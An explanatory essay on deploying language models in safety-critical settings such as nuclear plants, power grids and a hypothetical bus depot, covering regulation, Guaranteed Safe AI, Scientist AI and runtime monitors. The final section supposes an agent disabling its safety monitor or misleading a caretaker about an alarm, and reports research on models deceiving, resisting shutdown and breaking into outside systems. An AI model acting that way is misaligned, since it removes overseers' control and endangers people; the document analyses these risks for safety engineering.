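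Faults can also spread to plant systems through networks, as they did in two incidents involving older software. In 2003 a computer worm reached the Davis-Besse plant through a contractor's connection and disabled a display of safety readings for nearly five hours, while the reactor was already shut down for repairs. In 2008 an engineer at the Hatch plant in Georgia updated a computer on the business network that exchanged data with a control system. When the computer restarted, it reset the data in the control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a loss of cooling water and shut down the reactor, which stayed off for two days.

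American plants now isolate their control and safety networks, usually with devices that let data out but not in. An AI assistant in the office can therefore read plant data but can't send commands. This barrier doesn't stop a technician in the pump room from following a wrong instruction from the assistant. Letting an AI agent change work orders or prepare software updates could also weaken the barrier, because staff would then carry the agent's output across it.

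### From advice to control

Nuclearn (2026) announced in August that it would work with GSE Solutions, which makes training simulators for nuclear operators. GSE plans to add AI that writes training scenarios, summarises how trainees performed and explains the physics. Nuclearn plans to use simulator data for tools that advise operators. An error in training could be harder to correct than a wrong answer on the job, since a trainee may act on a false explanation years after learning it. GSE says training must remain traceable and consistent with approved procedures.

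*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a trial of GPT-4o as an adviser on laboratory equipment for studying the cooling of small reactors. Researchers gave the model sensor readings in ordinary language, along with instructions that included temperature limits of 80°C for the coolant loops and 200°C for the heaters. When a situation was ambiguous, the model asked for more information instead of guessing. The model could not operate the equipment, so a wrong answer could have done harm only if someone acted on it.

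*OperAItor* (2026) provides better figures on how language models respond to faults, using a simulated chemical plant. Without an agent, 18 fault scenarios stopped the plant. With agents built on three small models, including GPT-5 nano, between five and eight did. The agents saved 52% to 66% of the money that the faults would have cost. A similar result at a reactor could improve safety as well as save money, since fewer stops would mean fewer demands on the protection system. The simulated plant had 11 independent safety functions, so it did not rely on the agents in an emergency.

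Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, had a language model move the control rods of a simulated pressurised-water reactor. The model had 360 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They first trained it on valid rod commands, so that it learned what a possible command looks like, and then trained it to match commands to changes in power. When they skipped the first step, the model almost never succeeded.

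In each test, the model received the reactor's current power and a target that required a change of up to 50%. It answered with six numbers that set the position, timing and speed of two groups of control rods. The simulator carried out the command, and the researchers compared the final power with the target. They ran 2,000 tests on each version of the model.

| Result | Trained on 1,000 examples | Trained on 100,000 examples |
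|---|---|---|
| Runs within 1% of the target | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Average error | 10.05% | 0.61% |

The larger version came within 5% of the target in 97.4% of runs and never missed by more than 10%. It also came to move a single group of rods more often than both, although its training data contained many examples of moving both. Lee and colleagues consider this a sign that it had learned the most reliable method. A reactor operator would probably welcome this too, because moving one group is simpler and easier to check.

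Two thousand runs without a large miss show with 95% confidence that the true rate of large misses is below about 0.15%. At that rate, a plant that changed its power three times a day could still have one or two a year. The true rate may be far lower, but these estimates apply only to conditions like those in the test, where the rods always started from the same positions and no sensor failed. The model also got no readings after it gave its command, whereas an ordinary controller keeps measuring the power and correcting the rods. Lee and colleagues propose the model as one part of a system with other layers of checking and protection, and don't claim that it is safe on its own.

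Khlaaf warned about this kind of use in November 2026. Companies have the most reason to want it in small reactors, because a reactor with a twentieth of the usual output can't easily pay for the same number of operators, and some designs are meant for remote places. POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* reports that Idaho National Laboratory and Nvidia announced in February 2026 that they would work together on PROMETHEUS, a planned demonstration of an AI-driven autonomous reactor, though an autonomous reactor doesn't have to use a language model.

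The US Department of Energy wants to use AI to cut operating costs by more than half while keeping a human in the loop. One of its officials, Rian Bahran, has suggested that AI could reduce the human share of running a plant to 5%, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *L'AIEA envisage d'accroître l'efficacité des centrales avec l'IA*. The two aims are compatible in principle, but the fewer people a plant employs, the less time each has to check what the AI recommends.

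### What the regulators permit

The joint paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators sorts uses of AI into four regions by how much harm a failure could cause and how much the system acts on its own. It doesn't exclude AI from any function. The two examples in the second row come from the regulators.

| | People can check the output first | Little or no time to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little effect on safety** | Region 1: searching for background documents | Region 2: rescheduling routine work automatically |
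| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region 3: helping to design or maintain safety systems | Region 4: control and protection algorithms |

The question about grease for the emergency pumps belongs in region 3, even though the assistant that answers it is ordinary office software. The regulators want a robust check of every output in that region, because an unnoticed error could seriously affect safety. A plant that approved an assistant for region 1 would therefore need to either stop staff from using it for work on safety equipment or check its answers about that equipment more strictly.

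The three regulators are most sceptical about region 4. They write that no method exists for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone can't give any significant assurance for most AI systems. This may be too sweeping for a fixed model with one narrow job, like the hospital's boiler adviser, but it is right for reactor protection, where nobody has a representative sample of accidents. They say some uses would be "very challenging to justify", which discourages applications but doesn't forbid them.

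They prefer to surround the AI with a guard built from the simplest possible conventional equipment. They also accept that AI can sometimes be worth its risks. A machine that handles radioactive material inside a sealed box, for example, might occasionally damage the box but spare workers a dose of radiation.

No standard exists specifically for an AI adviser in the control room. The plant operator would have to choose the closest existing standards, find where they don't fit a learning system and add protections there. The regulators also point out that reactor staff can memorise the logic behind their instruments and compare a doubtful gauge with another one, but have no similar way to check a language model. They may therefore either ignore its advice or stop questioning it.

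ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) presents the paper as a step towards letting companies use AI where it is safe and secure. The paper states that it is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and each regulator can still reject a use that another has accepted. Twelve days after the paper was published, the NRC held a workshop on how its rules apply to AI, to prepare for future safety reviews, according to its *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*. An NRC-funded study found fewer than 100 gaps in those rules but no practical AI standards from elsewhere that could fill them, The Markup reports.

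The International Atomic Energy Agency published a report on deploying AI in nuclear power in 2025. Techniques de l'Ingénieur describes the agency's position as cautious, holding that AI should remain a supervised aid and never replace human expertise. The agency advises governments and can't bind plant operators.

In September 2026 the NRC was preparing a new AI strategy, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. NRC officials spoke mainly about the commission's own work, such as reducing inspectors' paperwork. If the strategy doesn't cover AI in plants, a company that wants a language model in its control room will still have to propose standards for judging the model and persuade the NRC that the standards are strict enough.

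## Whether a general-purpose model can be safe by design

A system is safe by design when its construction excludes or limits a hazard, so that safety does not depend on correcting faults found later. People who say that AI can be safe by design may mean the model, the system around it, or equipment that no model could misuse, and each claim needs different evidence. For example, a simple guard of the kind the nuclear regulators prefer can make a plant safe without making the AI inside it any safer.

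### Three claims about a bus depot

Suppose a language model controls how fast each of 40 electric buses charges overnight at a depot. Each charger can draw 100 kilowatts, but the depot's supply cable can carry only 3 megawatts. If the model misreads the timetable and sets every charger to full power, the chargers would draw 4 megawatts. An unprotected cable would overheat and could start a fire.

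A safe model would never give such an order, so the claim that this model is safe is false. The depot can still be safe, because a separate controller measures the chargers' total power and cuts each charger to 75 kilowatts when the total passes 3 megawatts. This keeps the cable cool despite the model's dangerous mistake.

The depot could also have bought 70-kilowatt chargers. All 40 together draw 2.8 megawatts, so no command from a model or an intruder could overload the cable. Engineers prefer to remove hazards this way where they can, but a bus that comes in late could no longer charge at 100 kilowatts. The smaller chargers also remove only the risk of overload. If the model left every charger off all night, the buses that take patients to dialysis would have flat batteries in the morning.

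### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose the best-known plan for giving AI the kind of guarantee that engineers give a bridge, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing can't provide that guarantee. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. Bridges became safer because engineers developed better theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4% per decade.

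Their plan has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes. For the depot, the world model would cover the cable, the chargers and the weather, and the specification might be that the cable never gets hotter than 90°C.

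The verifier can examine the AI itself or check each of the AI's orders before the order reaches the chargers. If it checks the orders, the AI can remain a black box. Guaranteed Safe AI is therefore often a claim about a system that contains an AI, rather than about the AI itself.

An obvious objection to the world model is that the world is too complicated to describe accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the description can include its own uncertainty. For example, it can cover many ways people might behave and require the verifier to check them all. They add that every AI safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

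This is a fair reply, but small uncertainties add up. If the world model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps guarantees safety only with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a minute and an ε of one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety over a year is about 59%. Raising it to 99.9% would require an ε of about two in a billion. Engineers could instead approve the AI for a short period and correct the world model before each renewal.

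The specification is harder to justify. Suppose it requires that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. Engineers could forbid advice that the model believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably tell what a neural network believes. They could also limit something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but the system may then reduce complaints without reducing harm.

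Dalrymple and colleagues answer that engineers can often define safety for the whole system when they can't define it for a part. For example, nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every possible picture, but it is easy to define a car hitting one. In AI Frontiers, Dalrymple gives similar examples for a power grid, such as a minimum voltage or a minimum duration of backup power. This approach works for cars and grids because instruments can detect a collision or a low voltage, but it helps much less with specifying a tool that drafts intelligence reports.

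The objection to the verifier is that proving even simple properties of ordinary software takes scarce specialists a lot of work. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of that work. Nobody would have to trust the AI that found a proof, since a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof. Where a proof is not feasible, they would accept a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

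Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the plan as an exception among the AI safety frameworks they examined, but they find only three of the eight steps of conventional safety engineering in it: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying the result. The plan doesn't explicitly include hazard analysis, validation of the requirements or the overall safety case, which they consider the most difficult and failure-prone steps. A proof that the software met its requirements would have done little to prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because the software did meet them. In the depot example, a perfect proof about the cable would not protect the dialysis patients unless someone had thought of the risk to them.

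### How large a network engineers can verify

Proving that a neural network has some property means showing that the property holds for every input in some range. In a common type of network, each unit either passes its signal on or outputs zero. With 300 units, there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations of these states, so verification tools work out limits for large groups of combinations at once.

Each network in ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft and a standard example in neural-network verification, has 300 units. Researchers have proved properties of these networks over wide ranges of inputs, for example that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Verification tools can also handle much bigger networks if the question is narrower. One of the largest in VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these tools,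 is the image classifier VGG16, which has about 138 million parameters. The tools have to show that its label for a picture stays the same when the picture changes very slightly.

Even GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many. Faster tools may narrow that gap, but they won't supply the missing specification. A tool can check whether a model gives nearly identical pictures the same label, but not whether it gives a true answer to any question.

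Ammann concedes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She suggests looking for a certificate instead. One kind is a quantity that always falls until the grid settles, like the height of a ball in a bowl. Engineers who find such a quantity know that the grid will settle and don't need to follow every path it could take. AI could search for the quantity, which is hard to find but much easier to check.

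### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA runs the £59 million programme, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

ARIA has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so the abilities he wanted to pay for would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to mathematical tools. It then dropped a planned funding round for uses involving physical equipment, such as power grids, and chose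 cybersecurity as the first application. Existing projects involving physical equipment will run to their scheduled end, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann, who has taken over as director, thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

ARIA made these decisions because of the speed of AI progress and the growing danger of cyberattacks, so they don't show that the mathematics failed. But a guaranteed AI controller for a grid was one of the programme's most attractive promises, and it now has a lower priority, with the programme due to end in 2027. The project that ARIA highlights is on the supply of medicines. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their work and identified promising uses, which it is now working with companies to build and test.

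A less ambitious proposal may help the grid sooner. Power and water companies now send signals over the internet that once went through dedicated wires, and Dalrymple wants to protect these connections with a firewall that has been proved correct. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is a good precedent. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. AI might now write such software and its proof much faster. The AI would finish its work before the firewall went into service, so any mistakes it made later could not affect the firewall.

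### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to make the model itself safe. His non-profit, LawZero, is designing a "Scientist AI" that would predict without trying to achieve anything. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero describe agency as resting on intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world. They want to develop only intelligence and restrict the other two.

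In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design of the Scientist AI and give a mathematical argument for its safety. An ordinary language model learns to continue text as people would, and they fear that it also learns to flatter, deceive or protect itself as people do. The Scientist AI would treat most text as evidence about its author. If a shipping company writes that a vessel carries furniture, the training data would record that the company wrote this on a certain date. The model would treat "the vessel carries furniture" as a separate statement and estimate its probability.

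Training aims to make the model give the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. It never rewards the model for what happens after someone uses an answer. Developers also must not choose between versions by comparing how they performed in service. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence-invariance, and it is meant to give the model no incentive to steer events.

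Separate code then controls which answers are released. It uses the model to estimate how likely an answer is to cause a particular harm, compares this with the likelihood of that harm if no answer is given, and withholds the answer when the difference is too large.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous model:

chance of a dangerous model ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous models among those that do equally well on the training objective, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous model would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a dangerous model would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that *C* is small because nothing in the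 training favours such models. These arguments don't measure either number, so the theorem is mainly useful for identifying the two numbers researchers have to establish.

Bengio and colleagues argue that if a goal-seeking process formed inside the network, it would either show in the written explanations the model gives for its predictions or distort many predictions at once, which the training penalises. They concede that beliefs the model can't put into words might stay hidden.

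For a power company or a reactor builder, the bigger difficulty is that the theorem covers hidden goals but not misuse, malicious instructions hidden in the input, agents built on top of the model, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The wrong leakage limit in the reactor safety report was, as far as anyone can tell, an honest mistake. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that confident errors become vanishingly rare as computing power grows, but their argument applies in the limit of unlimited computing power and gives no error rate for a real machine. The model may also honestly report that there is no hazard if the data contain no sign of one.

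LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The design is also partly unfinished, because Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but give no complete method for it. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by Nvidia to train and evaluate core components at scale. LawZero hopes the finished model will check the actions of other AI systems. It could be valuable in that role, but engineers would need evidence that it is accurate as well as honest.

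### Whether anyone can eliminate hallucination

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu et al., 2024) proves that developers can't train a language model never to make honest mistakes. The proof lists all possible language models, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and all possible questions, Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on. It then constructs a world in which the right answer to Q₁ differs from M₁'s answer, the right answer to Q₂ differs from both M₁'s and M₂'s answers, and so on. In that world, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong. M₅, for example, is wrong about Q₅ and every later question. More training doesn't help, because the improved model was already on the list.

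The proof assumes that there are infinitely many questions, that the right answers can be defined in any way, however contrived, and that anything other than the right answer counts as a hallucination. It shows that no model can be right about everything in every conceivable world, but not how often a model will be wrong about protective relays in the real world. If a depot's staff only ever ask 500 questions, its engineers can store the right answers in a table.

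The last assumption matters most, because a model that is free to abstain can avoid hallucinating entirely. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and answers "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program could be built, but it would not be general-purpose.

Kalai and colleagues' own results start from different assumptions. Their theorem on pretraining applies only while the model's probabilities stay close to those of its training text, which is no longer true of a model that abstains whenever it is unsure. Their other point, that tests reward guessing, depends only on how people score the tests, and no mathematical result prevents them from changing that. Suppose a model knows the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If a right answer earns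 one point and anything else earns none, the model scores 500 by abstaining and about 550 by guessing. Guessing also produces about 450 wrong answers, which don't affect the score. If testers took off a point for each wrong answer, guessing would score about 100 and abstaining would still score 500.

A model can abstain when it should only if it can detect when it is likely to be wrong, and in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues most wrong answers contained no sign of doubt. The people using the model also need a way to proceed without an answer. A bus depot can charge its buses on last week's schedule, but an officer assessing a possible missile attack has no such default.

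In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) asks for consistency as well as accuracy, meaning that the same input should always give the same output. Engineers can get close to this by using a fixed copy of a model and setting its temperature to zero, but the model may then make the same mistake every time. Carchidi wants the US government to invest $1.5 billion over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. Rules would be easier to inspect than parameters. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers don't have a strong understanding of how neuro-symbolic systems work in any particular case either.

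### Why nobody can check "safe for every use"

Engineers can only verify a claim that some observation could prove false, such as "The chargers never draw more than 3 megawatts in total." A promise that a language model is safe for every use doesn't meet this condition. Instructions such as "Restart the burner now" or "Charge all 40 buses at 100 kilowatts" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the circumstances. Whether the charging order is safe depends on how much power the cable can carry, so it can't be determined by a rule about the words alone.

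A rule that took the cable into account would need a description of the depot, and a rule for every use would need a description of every place where anyone might use the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from 0 to 7. A level 7 specification would cover everything people might want in all contexts. Nobody has written one, and people would probably not agree on it if someone did, because they want conflicting things.

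Some guarantees hold in almost every setting. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. In both cases engineers can define exactly what the machine must not do. But each guarantee excludes one hazard, and no number of them will make a system safe for every use.

### Runtime assurance

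With runtime assurance, a simple, verified component checks or overrides an unverified one during operation. The classic version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that operators could try new control software without endangering the equipment. It has a complex controller that performs well but isn't fully trusted, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches control between them.

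In the depot, the language model is the complex controller. The simple one is a fixed schedule that charges every bus at 40 kilowatts, or 1.6 megawatts in total. The system works like this:

1. Every minute, the model proposes a charging rate for each bus.
2. The monitor reads the cable's temperature from its own sensor and calculates how hot the cable could get before the fixed schedule could take effect.
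3. If the result is below 90°C, the monitor passes the model's order to the chargers.
4. If it isn't, the monitor blocks the order and starts the fixed schedule.
5. The model regains control only when the cable has cooled to 80°C, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

Suppose the cable heats up by at most 1°C a minute, even with every charger at full power. Up to a minute can pass before the next check, and the fixed schedule takes two minutes to reach all the chargers. The cable can therefore gain 3°C before it starts to cool, so the monitor has to step in at 87°C.

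Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the fixed schedule, which are both small. The cable will stay below 90°C even if the model hallucinates or its vendor replaces it without warning, but only if three conditions are met.

The safe envelope, the set of states in which the system is safe, has to be complete. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a few measurements may be enough to define it even for a reactor core, as with the hospital boiler. The depot's envelope is incomplete if it covers only the cable. A bus that needs 200 kilowatt-hours before leaving at five in the morning takes five hours to charge at 40 kilowatts, so the monitor must also start the fixed schedule at midnight if the bus is still empty.

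The monitor also has to be independent, like the boiler's shutdown system, with its own sensor and with settings the model can't change. Dalrymple and colleagues want the monitor to look for signs that the world model is wrong, as it would be if the depot installed ten more chargers without telling the engineers.

Finally, the fallback must work in time. If the depot's fallback were a caretaker who needed 30 minutes to drive in, the monitor would have to call him at 59°C, and on a warm evening the model would hardly ever be in charge. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching everything off is not always safe, for example when a self-driving car is in traffic. The fallback must also cope when many systems need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on because the traffic signals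 were dead. According to Carchidi, the company's remote staff seem to have been overwhelmed.

### A cable and an intelligence report

The three conditions are realistic for a cable and almost impossible to meet for a judgement about what a ship is carrying.

| Condition | Cable at the depot | Report that a ship carries nuclear parts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete safe envelope | Cable below 90°C and every bus charged by morning | No measurable boundary between true and false reports |
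| Independent monitor | Separate sensor and a small program | Another analyst or model, probably with the same sources |
| Fallback that works in time | Fixed schedule within two minutes | Waiting, if nothing urgent depends on the answer |

The cable's limit comes from physics, a cheap sensor can measure how close the cable is to it, and reducing the current always reduces the heat. Power lines on a large grid are somewhat harder to monitor because cutting the flow on one line can push more power onto others. The monitor then has to run a calculation for the whole network, such as the contingency check that detects an insecure dispatch.

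To catch the false report about the Chinese ship, a monitor would have had to find out whether the cargo included nuclear parts, the same question the analyst had asked the chatbot. A second model might well have caught the mistake by comparing the report with the manifest. But it could also have misread the same entry in the same way, and its approval might have made officers less careful.

Waiting was a reasonable fallback in that case because the navy could probably have stopped the ship a day later. It would be a poor fallback after a warning of incoming missiles.

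Software can still enforce a few useful rules, such as refusing to release a report that lacks the manifest entry or a second analyst's signature. An engineer can verify that such a rule works, but the rule guarantees only that someone had the chance to notice a mistake. The software would still release a false report if it had the entry and both signatures.

### When the model can act beyond its task

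If a guard can protect a cable from any model, the model's own safety may not seem to matter. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a similar position in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender will use it for advertising or fraud. They conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, for example in email filters.

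Carchidi also reports their observation that language models are largely absent from safety-critical work because testers can't anticipate all the conditions there. The observation fits power grids and reactors, where the models mostly handle documents, but it no longer fits the armed forces as well.

The opposing view is that a guard contains a model only if all the model's actions have to pass through it. The depot's model only sends out 40 numbers, so engineers can list the worst it can do. An agent with the same job, but also an email account and access to the depot's computers, could raise the monitor's temperature limit or write to the caretaker that the alarm is faulty. It wouldn't need a secret plan to do this. It might do it just because the monitor was getting in the way of its orders to have every bus full by five.

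Evidence is growing that models can behave in this way. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models deceived people, acted to preserve themselves, recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour, or resisted being shut down before they had finished a task. In 2026 AI companies also disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had broken into the computers of outside organisations. These incidents show that the barriers around a model can fail when the model is good at finding gaps in them. They don't show that an ordinary office assistant would attack a power company, because these agents had tools for breaking into computers and instructions to use them on a target.

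Narayanan and Kapoor's side can answer that the depot chose to give the agent the email account and the passwords. Without them, the agent can again send only 40 numbers, and the guard works. This answer is convincing for the depot, but companies want a general-purpose model because it can read any document and use any tool, and each restriction makes it more like the narrow controller it was supposed to replace.

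Even a model with no network access can affect equipment through the people who read its advice, for example if a technician bypasses an interlock because the model recommended it. Engineers can base nearly the whole safety case on a verified monitor if the model can only send numbers to that monitor. They would also need evidence about how the model behaves if it is an agent with broad access or an adviser that people trust, and nobody yet knows how to produce that evidence to the standard required of a shutdown system.
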